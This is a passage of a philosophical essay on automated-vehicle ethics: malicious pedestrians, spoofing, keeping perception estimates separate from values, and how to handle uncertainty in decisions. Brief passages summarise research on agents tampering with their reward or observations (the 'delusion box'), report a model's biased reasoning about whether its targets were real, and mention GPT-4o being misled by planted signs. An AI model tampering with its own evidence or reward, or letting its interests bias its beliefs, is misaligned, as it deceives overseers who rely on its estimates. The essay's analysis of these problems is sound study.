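Someone can also exploit a car's ethical trade-off to endanger its passengers without spoofing its sensors. In *Information, uncertainty and the manipulability of artificial intelligence autonomous vehicles systems*, Osório and Pinto (2019) consider a pedestrian who deliberately steps in front of a car because he knows that it will put his safety ahead of its passengers'. The perception system may detect his position correctly, but the car has no information about his intention.

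In one numerical example, protecting the passengers has a 50% chance of harming the pedestrian, and protecting the pedestrian has a 25% chance of harming the passengers. Both harms are equally bad, with a value of 1. A car that counts everyone equally protects the pedestrian. A malicious pedestrian who knows this risks nothing and gains a benefit, also worth 1, whenever the passengers are harmed.

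Now suppose the car's choice is partly random, and it protects the passengers with probability μ. The malicious pedestrian can expect:

(1 − μ) × 0.25 − μ × 0.5

A person gains nothing on average by stepping out once μ reaches one third. Osório and Pinto produce this randomness by adding noise to the car's comparison of the two harms. A large amount of noise gives a μ of 0.401, which removes the person's incentive to step out, but half as much noise gives 0.309, which is too low to remove it.

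The drawback is that the car cannot tell a malicious pedestrian from an honest one who has stumbled into the road, so both face the same random choice. With the larger amount of noise, the expected harm in each such encounter rises from 0.25 to about 0.35. Noise can also encourage the malicious pedestrian to step out. When Osório and Pinto swap the two probabilities, a car without noise always protects its passengers, so he has no reason to do so. With the larger amount of noise, the car protects him often enough to make stepping out worthwhile.

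They consider three other remedies. A manufacturer could keep the rule secret, but people could work it out by watching what the cars do. Secrecy would also conflict with the transparency wanted by Geisslinger and colleagues, who see an explicit limit on risk as a way to let society debate how much risk to accept. Cities could restrict how people and automated cars interact, but rebuilding roads for this would be very expensive. Cars could always put their passengers first, which would remove the incentive but sometimes cause more harm than necessary. It would also conflict with a requirement that Geisslinger takes from 2022 EU legislation, which forbids ranking the lives of people outside a fully automated vehicle below those of people inside it.

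The argument is theoretical. It assumes that the pedestrian knows the rule and judges the probabilities and harms as the car does. It shows that he would have an incentive, but doesn't show that anyone has acted on it. Milder abuse seems more likely. Osório and Pinto quote the philosopher Lin's warning that drivers may cut in front of an automated car because they know it will slow down or swerve.

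Random choice would be even less useful against spoofing. It deters the malicious pedestrian because he might get hurt, but someone who makes a car detect a phantom pedestrian does not have to stand in the road. If we set the harm he risks to zero in the calculation above, his expected payoff is (1 − μ) × 0.25, which is positive unless the car always protects its passengers. Randomizing would increase the danger to honest pedestrians without removing the spoofer's incentive.

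Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that their responsibility term could discourage people from deliberately running in front of cars, because it would give less weight to the risk they face. But it would also give less weight to the risk faced by a child who ran after a ball, unless the software made an exception for children, which would require it to recognise them reliably. Route Fifty's *AI for self-driving cars doesn’t account for crime* describes a more ambitious proposal from the researcher Veljko Dubljević, who wants cars to consider whether a person's intentions are good or bad, as well as the action and its consequences. This would directly address the problem of malicious pedestrians. But a person's intentions are much harder to detect than their position, and a car that wrongly attributed malice to someone could give them less protection when they most needed it.

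## Keeping beliefs apart from values: what it means and whether it is possible

A wrong estimate can lead an agent with reasonable values to a harmful choice, so engineers have reason to correct its estimates without disturbing its values. This requires *separation*, which means keeping the agent's estimates of fact distinct from its weighing of values. The word covers three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

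### Three kinds of separation

A system has *separate components* if one part estimates the facts and another weighs the values. It has *separate information* if the stakes don't alter an estimate after it is made and before it is used in the decision. It has *separate justification* if evidence alone can justify the estimate, without appeal to the consequences of a mistake.

Suppose the evidence available to the car at dusk supports a 5% chance that there is a person ahead. Each of these designs lacks one kind of separation and has the other two:

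- A detector calculates 5% but sends the planner 50%, because its engineers were afraid of missing someone. Evidence alone supports the original 5%, but the stakes changed the number on its way to the decision, so the information is not separate.
- The planner receives exactly the number that the detector calculates, but that number is 15%. The detector learned from images in which people had labelled every doubtful shape as a person, to be on the safe side. The justification is not separate, because the extra ten points come from the labellers' caution.
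- A single program calculates 5% from the evidence, multiplies it by the harm of a collision and chooses an action. It lacks only separate components.

A car with both the inflated report and the cautious labels would have only one of the three kinds of separation, which is separate components. A diagram of its software, with one box for perception and another for planning, would look the same as the diagram for a car with all three.

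Keeping beliefs apart from values means that neither an agent's preferences nor the stakes of a decision change what it believes. Facts can still affect how its values apply. For example, a planner may reasonably give a pedestrian more protection than someone inside a vehicle. The stakes can also guide what evidence the agent collects. A car can keep a camera on a possible child for longer than on a possible bag, as long as the images determine what it concludes.

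### The case for separation

The argument for separation has four premises:

1. People can trace a bad decision to a wrong estimate or a wrong weighting.
2. They can correct the estimates without changing the values.
3. The people entitled to set the values are able to set them.
4. An agent whose preferences affect its beliefs may come to believe whatever suits it.

Even when the components are separate, tracing an error requires a log of the estimate before any adjustment. If a crash log shows only that the planner received an estimate of 50%, an investigator cannot tell whether misleading sensor data produced that figure or the detector's engineers had built in a safety margin.

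The braking example shows why corrections are easier when beliefs are kept apart from values. With the values in that example, the car should brake hard when the chance of a pedestrian is above one in eighty. Suppose the detector multiplies small probabilities by ten, to be safe. The planner already accounts for how bad a collision would be, so this adjustment counts the same harm twice, and the car brakes hard when the real chance is only one in 800. Later, engineers notice that the detector's probabilities don't match actual frequencies and correct them. The car then no longer brakes hard when the chance is between one in 800 and one in eighty, although nobody has decided that pedestrians matter less. If the engineers wanted extra caution, they should have put it in the planner's weights, where correcting the detector would not have removed it.

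The third premise is about authority. An engineer who tunes a detector has no special right to decide how much risk a pedestrian should bear for a passenger's comfort. A legislature or regulator has a better claim, but can act on it only if the trade-off is visible. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, points out that an instrument can carry the value judgements of the people who built it long after its users have forgotten that anyone made a choice. Magnus calls this "value inertia", a term from Per Wikman-Svahn. A carmaker that buys a ready-made detector may acquire its supplier's judgements about acceptable error in the same way. Making these judgements visible lets people object to them, though it does not guarantee better values, since a legislature can also choose badly.

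The last premise concerns beliefs that follow preferences. Magnus distinguishes the value of believing something when it is true from the value of its being true. Having cancer is bad, but if you have it, believing that you do is good because you can then get treatment. An agent that confuses the two values engages in wishful thinking.

An artificial agent may also be able to change its own evidence. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) analysed idealised agents with access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. An agent that maximises reward would use the box to show itself whatever brings the most reward. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes would be satisfied by false observations that matched the goal. Of the four types they considered, only an agent that sought knowledge had no use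 for the box, because invented observations would teach it nothing about the world.

That result is theoretical and does not mean every learning agent will deceive itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between tampering with the rule that calculates an agent's reward and tampering with the information that the rule receives. It describes design principles that remove the incentive for both.

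The closest case in a recent model is Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning about whether its targets were real. The model's involvement in the task apparently affected its conclusions, though this does not establish that it had a preference in any deeper sense.

A driving system could develop a milder form of the problem without any tampering. Suppose engineers train perception and planning together and reward quick, smooth trips. If ignoring a faint sign of a pedestrian rarely leads to a collision in training, the system may learn to underestimate the chance that a pedestrian is there, because low estimates make for smoother trips. Putting perception and planning in separate components would not prevent this, since the training adjusts both. Engineers would have to train the estimates against what was actually on the road, regardless of the effect on the trip.

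### Whether accepting a claim requires values

All four premises would be weaker if no estimate could be free of values. Philosophers of science have debated this since the 1950s in terms of *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. How serious that risk is depends on the consequences of the mistake.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that because evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgements in the course of their reasoning, not only when they choose what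 to study.

How accurate a detector needs to be depends on what it is used for, and can't be determined from the images alone. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* discusses an example from the philosopher Johnson, in which a program distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. We would accept a lower accuracy if the program turned on an office light than if it kept a self-driving car from hitting people.

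Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is free of the virus than a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey. No single verdict suits both, because a standard strict enough for the doctor would be too strict for the vet. The scientist should therefore give them both the probability and let each combine it with the consequences of their own decision. Someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake can likewise weigh the chance that the ice will hold against the prospect of a soaking, without accepting that it is thick enough.

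Jeffrey's argument applies well to a detector, because a planner uses the same detection for several decisions. In the braking example, suppose easing off early would also spare the pedestrian, with only a fifth of the expected harm of hard braking. The car should then ease off at a probability of one in 400, a fifth of the one in 80 it needs for hard braking.

If the detector discards everything with less than a one in 80 chance of being a person, the planner never receives the weaker signals that should have made it ease off. If the detector reports everything above one in 400 simply as "person", the planner will brake hard too often. The detector can avoid both problems by passing the probability to the planner.

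Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires enough evidence. Jeffrey answered that it is not the scientist's business to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

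A detector can output 0.3 without accepting anything, because the number is just the result of a calculation. The engineers who release the detector, however, do have to accept that its numbers are reliable enough to use. How much testing this takes depends on what happens if they are wrong, so Rudner is right about the engineers. But they are deciding whether to use the numbers, which doesn't require changing them.

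### What a threshold implies

Rudner's argument implies that thresholds should reflect the cost of errors, but not how to set them. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, propose using signal detection theory, a mathematical framework for choosing cut-offs. They also suggest working backwards from an existing threshold to the values implicit in it. In a simple case, where the score is a calibrated probability and correct reports cost nothing, the best threshold is:

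t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

For Autoware's detectors, a threshold of 0.2 would imply that missing an object is four times as bad as reporting one that is not there, while a threshold of 0.35 would imply that it is less than twice as bad. Few people would accept the second ratio if the object were a pedestrian.

This does not reveal what Autoware's developers believe. The scores may not be calibrated, and a separate process can catch some of the objects the detectors drop. Kaivanto and Steel also note that people may choose thresholds for convenience or out of inertia. But such a threshold still distributes errors between pedestrians and passengers, even if nobody considered how to distribute them.

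Kaivanto and Steel add that the right threshold depends on the *base rate* (how common the thing in question is), and say that the philosophical debate has largely overlooked this. Suppose a sensor pattern is twenty times as likely when a person is present as when nobody is. Near a school, where one in 100 of the places the car checks contains a person, the pattern raises the chance that a person is present to about 17%. On a motorway, where one in 10,000 does, the chance rises to only 0.2%. With the values in the braking example, the car should brake near the school but not on the motorway.

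A fixed cut-off on the strength of the sensor evidence would therefore combine a fact about the surroundings with a value judgement. If an engineer lowers the cut-off, nobody can tell from the new number whether she thinks pedestrians are more common or more important. If the planner instead receives a probability that already includes the base rate, it only has to supply how bad each kind of error would be.

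### Values that enter before the estimate

Scientists rely on values to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and they can avoid that decision by reporting a probability instead. But Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values enter earlier, when scientists choose a method, record their data and interpret their results.

Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. The researchers examined slides of the rats' livers and recorded which ones showed tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Anyone who classifies a doubtful slide risks a false negative or a false positive. Too many false negatives make dioxin look safer than it is and lead to weak regulation, while too many false positives lead to needless regulation.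 Douglas therefore thinks that even recording the data requires judging which mistake is worse.

Labelled images raise the same problem. A detector learns from pictures in which people have marked the objects, and in some pictures nobody can be certain whether a dark shape is a person. The detector will report people more readily if the labellers were told to mark doubtful shapes as people than if they were told to mark only clear cases. When it gives a 30% chance that a shape is a person, that number partly reflects a choice about errors, and the planner has no information about that choice.

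One response would be to record the doubt. If six of ten labellers see a person and four do not, engineers can train the detector on that proportion instead of forcing a single label. Betz (2013) recommends a similar strategy to scientists in *In defence of the value free ideal*. He argues that they can avoid the allegedly value-laden decisions by making uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully, and he takes the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as his model. Instead of a precise probability, a scientist can give a range or say what follows if a certain assumption holds.

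A detector could report a probability range of 10% to 40%, or that something solid is in the lane without identifying it. Spoofing makes conditional claims especially useful. If a detector reports a probability of 90% on the stated assumption that nobody has falsified the sensor data, the planner can allow for the chance that the assumption is false.

Douglas raises two difficulties for strategies of this sort. First, some uncertainties are hard to estimate. For example, researchers who study the causes of disease often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for certain rare cancers, but nobody knows exactly how unreliable. Second, an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so somebody has to judge whether it is good enough, and that judgement again involves values. Douglas credits this point to Rudner and writes that, to her knowledge, his critics have not addressed it. Jeffrey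 did address it in the brief reply described above, though he did not claim to have resolved it.

The proportion of labellers who see a person measures how much they disagree. It can differ from the chance that a person was there, because all ten can make the same mistake. Unlike the scientists with the liver slides, engineers can often check a doubtful label against later frames, when the car was closer, or stage a scene in which they know where everyone is standing. This evidence can settle many doubtful cases without any judgement about which error is worse.

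Hedging also has a practical limit. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion by considering the form in which advisers must communicate their results. Form matters at least as much inside a car, because a planner can use only the kinds of information its designers provided for. If the planner accepts a single probability for each object, someone has to reduce "between 10% and 40%" to one number, and choosing 40% because the object might be a child would bring values back into the estimate.

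Douglas also makes a moral argument. We expect people to consider the consequences of their mistakes, and call them reckless or negligent if they don't. She thinks scientists could be exempt only if the search for truth outweighed everything else, which it does not, or if someone else took on the responsibility. In a car, the designers of the planner can take on much of it, but only for the uncertainties they are told about. An engineer who knows that the training labels are doubtful but doesn't tell them remains responsible for the result.

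### Training costs and the choice of classes

Values can also enter through the *loss*, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to minimise. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) examines this for classifiers that sort cases into two groups. A bank that uses one to approve loans may reject a customer who would have repaid or accept one who will not. If the bank values security over risk-taking, it sets a higher penalty for the second mistake, and training then produces a different model from the same data. The data do not determine the penalties, so Karaca concludes that modellers must make social value judgements to build such a classifier.

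Aiming for accuracy alone does not solve this. Karaca observes that when cancer is rare, a model that classifies every patient as healthy is highly accurate but useless. If one in 1,000 roadside objects is a person, a detector that never reports a person is likewise right 99.9% of the time.

Karaca wants the costs to reflect how much risk the model's intended users can tolerate. This is too narrow for a car, because the pedestrians who bear much of the risk are not its users. Even in the bank's case, the bank's attitude to risk may not account for the interests of creditworthy applicants who are turned down.

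Karaca's main example gives only yes-or-no answers. For a detector that outputs probabilities, unequal costs distort the number in a predictable way. Suppose the training loss counts missed people *k* times as heavily as false reports. With a common type of loss, plenty of data and a sufficiently flexible model, a detector that should report the probability *p* will instead report:

q = k × p / (k × p + 1 − p)

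If *k* is 10, a true probability of 5% becomes 0.5 / 1.45, or about 34%. The planner would take this for a factual estimate and multiply it by the harm of a collision, so the car would count the cost of missing someone twice. But an engineer who knows *k* can reverse the distortion:

p = q / (q + k × (1 − q))

This turns the 34% back into 5%, so information can still be kept separate from values when the detector is trained with unequal costs, provided someone records those costs. Alternatively, the engineer can train the detector with equal costs and let the planner account for the difference in harm.

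The correction is exact only under those ideal conditions. A real detector has limited capacity, so training it with a high penalty for missed people may make it better at distinguishing people and worse at distinguishing signs from posts. Reversing the formula would not undo this. In that case, the values have affected where the detector is accurate, which is reasonable.

The choice of classes is similar. Whether a detector has separate classes for children, wheelchair users or people lying in the road depends on whom its designers think it important to recognise. A detector with only a "pedestrian" class can be perfectly calibrated and still give the planner no way to treat a child differently from an adult. But the designers' reasons for including a "child" class are not evidence that a particular object is a child.

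Karaca draws a similar line between evaluating a model and measuring its fit when he moves on from model building. He holds that values bear on whether the model is good enough for its purpose and whether the test data represent people fairly, but not on how well the model fits the chosen test data, because researchers measure fit by comparing its predictions with the correct labels. On this point he sides with Jeffrey against Douglas. Her liver slides suggest, however, that the comparison is only as free of values as the labels are. If the labellers marked every doubtful shape in the test images as a person, a detector with the same bias will appear well calibrated.

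### Whether gaps in the evidence have to be filled with values

A broader argument, if correct, would make separate justification impossible. Any set of training data is compatible with many different models, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*, so a learning algorithm needs assumptions that go beyond the data. In Johnson's version of the argument, which Sterkenburg examines, assumptions that serve the search for truth cannot be cleanly separated from those that reflect social values, so machine-learning algorithms are inherently value-laden.

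Sterkenburg agrees that the assumptions are necessary. Mathematical results known as no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning algorithm performs badly in some possible circumstances, so each needs assumptions about which circumstances it will meet. But he thinks that needing assumptions doesn't by itself imply relying on values, because many assumptions are beliefs about the subject.

His example is a neural network from 1989 that learned to read handwritten digits. Its designers built in the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image would probably be worth detecting in other parts. Their reason was factual, since a loop looks much the same wherever it appears. A pedestrian detector can be built on the same sort of belief, that a person on the left of the picture looks like a person on the right. This belief could be wrong, but evidence can count for or against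 it, and it doesn't depend on how much anyone cares about pedestrians.

Sterkenburg argues that when evidence cannot ultimately justify an assumption, it does not follow that a social value must do so. We cannot ultimately prove that any regularity in past data will continue, a problem that goes back to the philosopher David Hume, but appealing to values does not prove it either.

Sterkenburg does not conclude that algorithms are free of values. The digit reader's training method needed a loss that changes smoothly, so it could not directly minimise the number of misread digits, and the designers substituted a different measure of error. Practical considerations such as ease of computation affect every real system, and he leaves open whether they belong with ethical and social values. Whether a detector overlooks a pedestrian because of a moral judgement or a computational shortcut makes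 little difference to her, but it matters to an engineer looking for the cause, because a shortcut can be a mistake even by the standards of the people who took it.

Sterkenburg sets aside the argument from inductive risk, which he says is generally regarded as the strongest argument for values in this area. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reject it in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, arguing that it adds nothing to the familiar point that scientific conclusions can be wrong, and that this point alone does not show that social values should decide how much evidence is enough. They think bringing in such values would invite wishful thinking and make disagreements harder to resolve.

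Part of their case depends on the hope that scientific disagreements eventually end in agreement, which doesn't help a car that has a second to decide. But they also distinguish between judging whether evidence is sufficient for a scientific claim and judging whether it is sufficient for a practical decision. A planner makes only the second kind of judgement. Their position is therefore compatible with a car braking when there is a one-in-eighty chance of a pedestrian, as long as nobody treats the decision to brake as evidence that one is there.

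### Which kind of separation survives

Many driving systems have separate components for perception and planning, so such a division is possible, but it does little on its own to keep beliefs apart from values. The inflated detector and the cautious labels can both occur in a system divided this way.

Beliefs cannot always be justified separately from values. Rudner is right that people must decide when an estimate is reliable enough to use. Douglas is right that values can affect the data, and Karaca is right that they can affect the training. A more limited separation is still possible. Once people have chosen the classes, the data and the standard of testing, they can use evidence to determine how well the estimates match the world, to the extent that the labels are accurate.

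Separate information is the easiest kind of separation to defend. Nothing in the debate shows that a detector must raise or lower its estimate because of what is at stake, and Jeffrey's argument gives a good reason for it not to. Engineers can also test for this separation by running the same recorded sensor data through the system twice, changing only the weight it gives to a pedestrian's safety. If the reported chance of a pedestrian changes, the values are affecting the estimate. If the system was trained as a whole, they would have to retrain it with the new weight before comparing, and it would need to produce an estimate they could read.

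This test would miss a bias already in the labels, because the bias would be present in both runs. Separate information therefore needs a record of the earlier choices, including the instructions to labellers, the penalties for errors used in training and the reasons for each threshold. With that record, people can do most of what the four premises describe. An investigator can find out that a high estimate came from cautious labelling, an engineer can correct it, and a regulator can decide whether the caution was justified. The record helps less with wishful thinking, because an agent that learns to distort its own estimates does not record that it has done so. To guard against that, people need to regularly compare the agent's estimates with what was actually there.

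## Whether ethics can be settled before the uncertainty is known

If a detector's estimates do not depend on the stakes, the planner receives an undistorted probability, and people have to supply the values. They could try to do this by asking what a car should do when it knows every relevant fact, and then handle the uncertainty with a mathematical rule. Philosophers disagree about whether values can be settled first in this way.

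Lundgren (2021) names the two positions in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*. On the *standard approach*, we first settle what is right in fully described cases, then apply a theory of rational choice to cases where some facts are unknown. On the *uncertainty approach*, which Lundgren defends, not knowing the facts changes the ethical question, so we have to examine the uncertain situation itself.

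Separating values from perception is more useful if the standard approach is right, because a legislature could then fix a car's values once and engineers could keep improving its perception without reopening the debate. Under the uncertainty approach, a change in the sensors' reliability could require a new value judgement.

### Values first, uncertainty second

Keeling (2019) defends the standard approach in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He compares trolley cases, in which the car knows the consequences of each action, to the ideal gas law in physics. No real gas is ideal, but the law still describes much of how real gases behave. An imaginary crash can likewise isolate one moral consideration.

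In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit the crowd and kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but save the crowd. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If so, avoiding harm cannot be all that matters, and the difference between killing people and letting them die may matter too. We can learn this from the case even if no such crash ever happens.

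The lesson goes into the car's *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is morally. When the car is unsure what will happen, it can combine these numbers with probabilities:

expected utility = p₁ × u₁ + … + pₙ × uₙ

Each *p* is the probability of one possible state of the world, and each *u* is the utility of taking the action in that state. Expected harm is a version of this sum that counts only harms. In Keeling's view, we use trolley cases to work out the utilities, not the probabilities. Under uncertainty we must also decide how to combine the two, but we still have to know what utility is before we can calculate an expected utility.

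Lundgren takes Keeling to endorse maximising expected utility, and adds that Keeling seems to have changed his view in a later thesis. But Keeling's 2019 paper describes maximising expected utility only as the best-known rule, and its argument would work with any rule that takes the utilities as given.

### Exposing people to risk

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, denies that probabilities and the values of certain outcomes are enough to determine the value of a risky option. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one person can repair the leak. If the managers send him in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected deaths are:

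- sending the repairman: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- releasing the gas: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10

Sending the repairman would minimise expected deaths. Hansson thinks that a rational person could still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair and would infringe his rights. It matters who imposes a risk, on whom, and whether that person agreed to it.

Lundgren thinks Nyholm and Smids apply this view to vehicles in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. They wrote, in a passage Keeling quotes, that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. They may have meant only that a car needs probabilities as well as values, which Keeling accepts. Lundgren prefers the stronger reading, that risks themselves need ethical evaluation, because Nyholm and Smids refer to Hansson. Nyholm (2023) restates the contrast in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for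 Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* but does not settle which reading is right. He describes Keeling's comparison with the gas law and then sets it aside. He also thinks trolley cases are useful, if only because comparing them with real crashes helps clarify what matters in the crashes.

*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that critics of trolley cases have to identify a difference between those cases and real crashes that prevents us from drawing conclusions about one from the other. Lundgren suggests that risk could be such a difference, because it raises moral questions that don't arise without it, such as whether people have a right not to be exposed to risk and whether its burdens and rewards should be shared fairly. Hansson points out that a strict right is impossible because every driver slightly raises other people's chance of being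 killed. We could limit the right to risks above a certain probability, but he argues that a theory of rights provides no basis for choosing that probability.

Keeling's best reply is that we can include rights and fairness in the utility function. He defines outcomes broadly enough to include how they came about, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows an outcome to include the act itself and the agent's motives. Suppose the wrong done to the repairman by sending him in is as bad as *w* deaths. Sending him in is then as bad as 0.9 + *w* deaths, so the managers should release the gas if *w* is greater than 9.1. This answers the objection that expected utility must ignore rights, and it gives people a figure to argue about.

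But the wrong in question is exposing someone to a 90% chance of death, and the managers commit it even if he survives. No fully described case contains this wrong, because in such a case he either certainly dies or certainly lives. To set *w*, and to decide how much smaller it should be at a risk of 50% or 1%, we have to think about uncertain cases directly. We can still use the formula, but we can no longer settle the ethics before considering the uncertainty. Nor can we do so when setting the maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, since a limit on risk is a judgement about uncertain harm.

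Orthodox decision theory also contains an argument that reverses the standard approach, using premises about uncertain choices to reach a conclusion about what is right when outcomes are known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from three main premises: expected utility theory, impartiality, and the principle that we should choose an option if it gives every person better prospects. Hansson sees no reason to put more trust in our judgements about cases with known outcomes, since we often have more experience of uncertain ones. He thinks we should adjust both sets of judgements to fit each other. This seems sensible for driving, because hardly anyone has faced a trolley case, while most drivers have had to decide how much room to give a cyclist.

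Hansson accepts that minimising expected deaths is a fairly safe way to reduce actual deaths when similar events happen often enough for chance to average out, as with seat-belt laws. This argument is stronger for automated cars than for the factory, because the software in a fleet of cars makes the same choices millions of times. However, it only supports reducing the total number of deaths, and the remaining deaths can still fall unfairly on a few people.

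### How fast to drive

Lundgren also argues that how fast a car should go depends on how reliably it can identify and avoid whatever is near its path. He concludes that the uncertainty changes the ethical evaluation.

The standard approach copes better with this example. Suppose, with invented figures, that driving faster down a street saves time worth 0.001 on the scale of harm, and that it adds 0.5 to the harm if the car fails to detect a pedestrian in time. If *m* is the probability of such a failure, the car should drive faster only when:

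0.5 × m < 0.001, which means m < 0.002

The car may go faster in clear weather, when *m* might be 0.0005, but should slow down in fog, when it might be 0.005. The value of time and the badness of a collision are the same in both cases. In this example, those values already imply that the acceptable limit is one failure in 500. Lundgren would say that someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, but a separate decision is necessary only if pedestrians have a claim not to face more than a certain risk, however much time driving faster would save.

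Lundgren mentions a position between the two approaches but does not pursue it. On this view, risk needs its own ethical evaluation, but we can do it once instead of in every context. This may be the most practical option for a manufacturer. Its planner would have one weight for harm and another for exposing people to risk, and would apply both to the probabilities its perception system produced. Beliefs and values would remain separate, but people would have to consider uncertainty when choosing the weights.

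### A perfect reasoner with a missing fact

Lundgren then imagines a machine that applies the correct moral theory perfectly. Three factors, A, B and C, can be ethically relevant, but the machine has inputs only for A and B. The following illustration uses invented numbers and assumes that the correct evaluation of a situation is the sum of all three factors.

| Situation | A | B | C | Correct evaluation | Machine's evaluation |
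|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

The machine ranks situation 1 above situation 2, although they are equally good. It also treats situations 1 and 3 as equal, although situation 3 is worse. In Lundgren's traffic version, under the correct theory, a car should spare a grandmother rather than a child, but a child rather than any other adult. A car that cannot tell grandmothers from other adults always spares the child, which is wrong whenever the adult is a grandmother. False inputs can cause the same errors.

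A defender of the standard approach can use probabilities to account for the missing input. If C is −2 in a tenth of situations that look like this one and 0 in the rest, the machine should subtract 0.2 from its evaluation. It will still misjudge individual situations, but so does Jill, the doctor who prescribes the safe drug knowing that one of the others would work better. The Stanford entry distinguishes what someone ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given their evidence, and the standard approach offers guidance based on evidence. Lundgren's machine goes wrong because it applies a theory meant for complete descriptions to an incomplete one. His case shows that a correct moral theory is not enough, which is consistent with the standard approach.

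This reply works for gaps designers know about. A car cannot see behind a parked van, but its designers can estimate how often a child is standing there. A possibility nobody has listed is much harder to include. In Keeling's model, the possible states of the world must cover every possibility, but Uber's software made no provision for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Designers can add "something we have not thought of" to the list, but they have little basis for estimating how likely it is or how much harm it would do.

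Spoofing falls between these two cases. Designers know that someone could falsify the sensor data, so they can include the possibility. But its probability depends on what attackers choose to do, and designers have almost no past data from which to estimate it. Hansson observes that truly known probabilities are rare outside textbook examples with dice and coins. When experts give an exact figure, the chance that they are mistaken may be the largest part of the risk.

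Designers could adopt a special rule for when they cannot estimate the probabilities, perhaps a cautious one, since many people are averse to unknown probabilities. Lundgren doubts that anyone could choose such a rule without making an ethical judgement, and he seems to be right. If a car brakes whenever a reading might be false, its passengers and the traffic behind bear a risk to protect people ahead, and we cannot use a theory of rational choice to decide whether that is fair.

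Lundgren's remaining objection is to principles that presuppose abilities no car has, such as Leben's proposal, which requires a car to estimate each person's chance of survival. Keeling agrees that such proposals assume too much knowledge. He thinks we should use trolley cases to work out what matters, so that engineers, philosophers and others can draw on this when designing a car, and not to produce a procedure for the car to follow. His view avoids Lundgren's objection, but it leaves the designers to decide what the car should be able to detect.

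### The cost of better inputs

That decision raises ethical questions of its own, which Lundgren calls the *input-selection problem*. Designers have to ask which inputs a machine needs to make sufficiently reliable decisions, and which are acceptable given the harm that using them could do. A car could guess from a simple image that someone who looks old and female is a grandmother, and it would often be wrong. Face recognition linked to a database might be more accurate, but it would make every car part of a mass surveillance system.

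Geisslinger and colleagues' planner avoids this problem because it ignores age, but other inputs involve similar trade-offs. For example, a car might use location signals from phones to detect pedestrians behind parked vans. It would miss fewer people, but it would also track people who had never chosen to use it. Lundgren points out that people near an automated car cannot properly opt out of such tracking. He also argues that they do not receive the benefits, but this is less convincing here because the pedestrians would be less likely to be hit. Avoiding obviously sensitive data does not remove the privacy risk either, and Lundgren cites research that predicted people's politics and sexuality from their Facebook likes.

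Extra inputs also take time to process. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers four metres in a fifth of a second, so inputs that would improve a machine's decisions if it had unlimited time may worsen them when it has to act quickly. Lundgren argues that more inputs also generally make a system harder to understand. He accepts that this is only a rule of thumb. A second sensor, for example, can help an investigator work out which of two readings was false. Each added input is also something that somebody can falsify. In the experiments with planted signs, GPT-4o was apparently easier to mislead because it was better at reading.

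Lundgren proposes that ethicists compare designs that are technically possible and ask what each one's extra certainty is worth. Raising a car's confidence about some fact from 80% to 99% may be very important, or it may not justify the surveillance involved. A defender of the standard approach can reply that the utility function can include privacy and be used to compare whole designs instead of single manoeuvres. This is a good reply, but a defender who gives it accepts Lundgren's main practical point, that ethicists advising on automated cars need to know what the available sensors can do and what they cost, as well as whom a car should spare in a crash.

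### Uncertainty about the values themselves

Designers may also be unsure which values are right. Lundgren quotes the philosophers MacAskill and Ord, who argue that we should treat moral and factual uncertainty the same way when we can compare the strength of reasons across moral theories.

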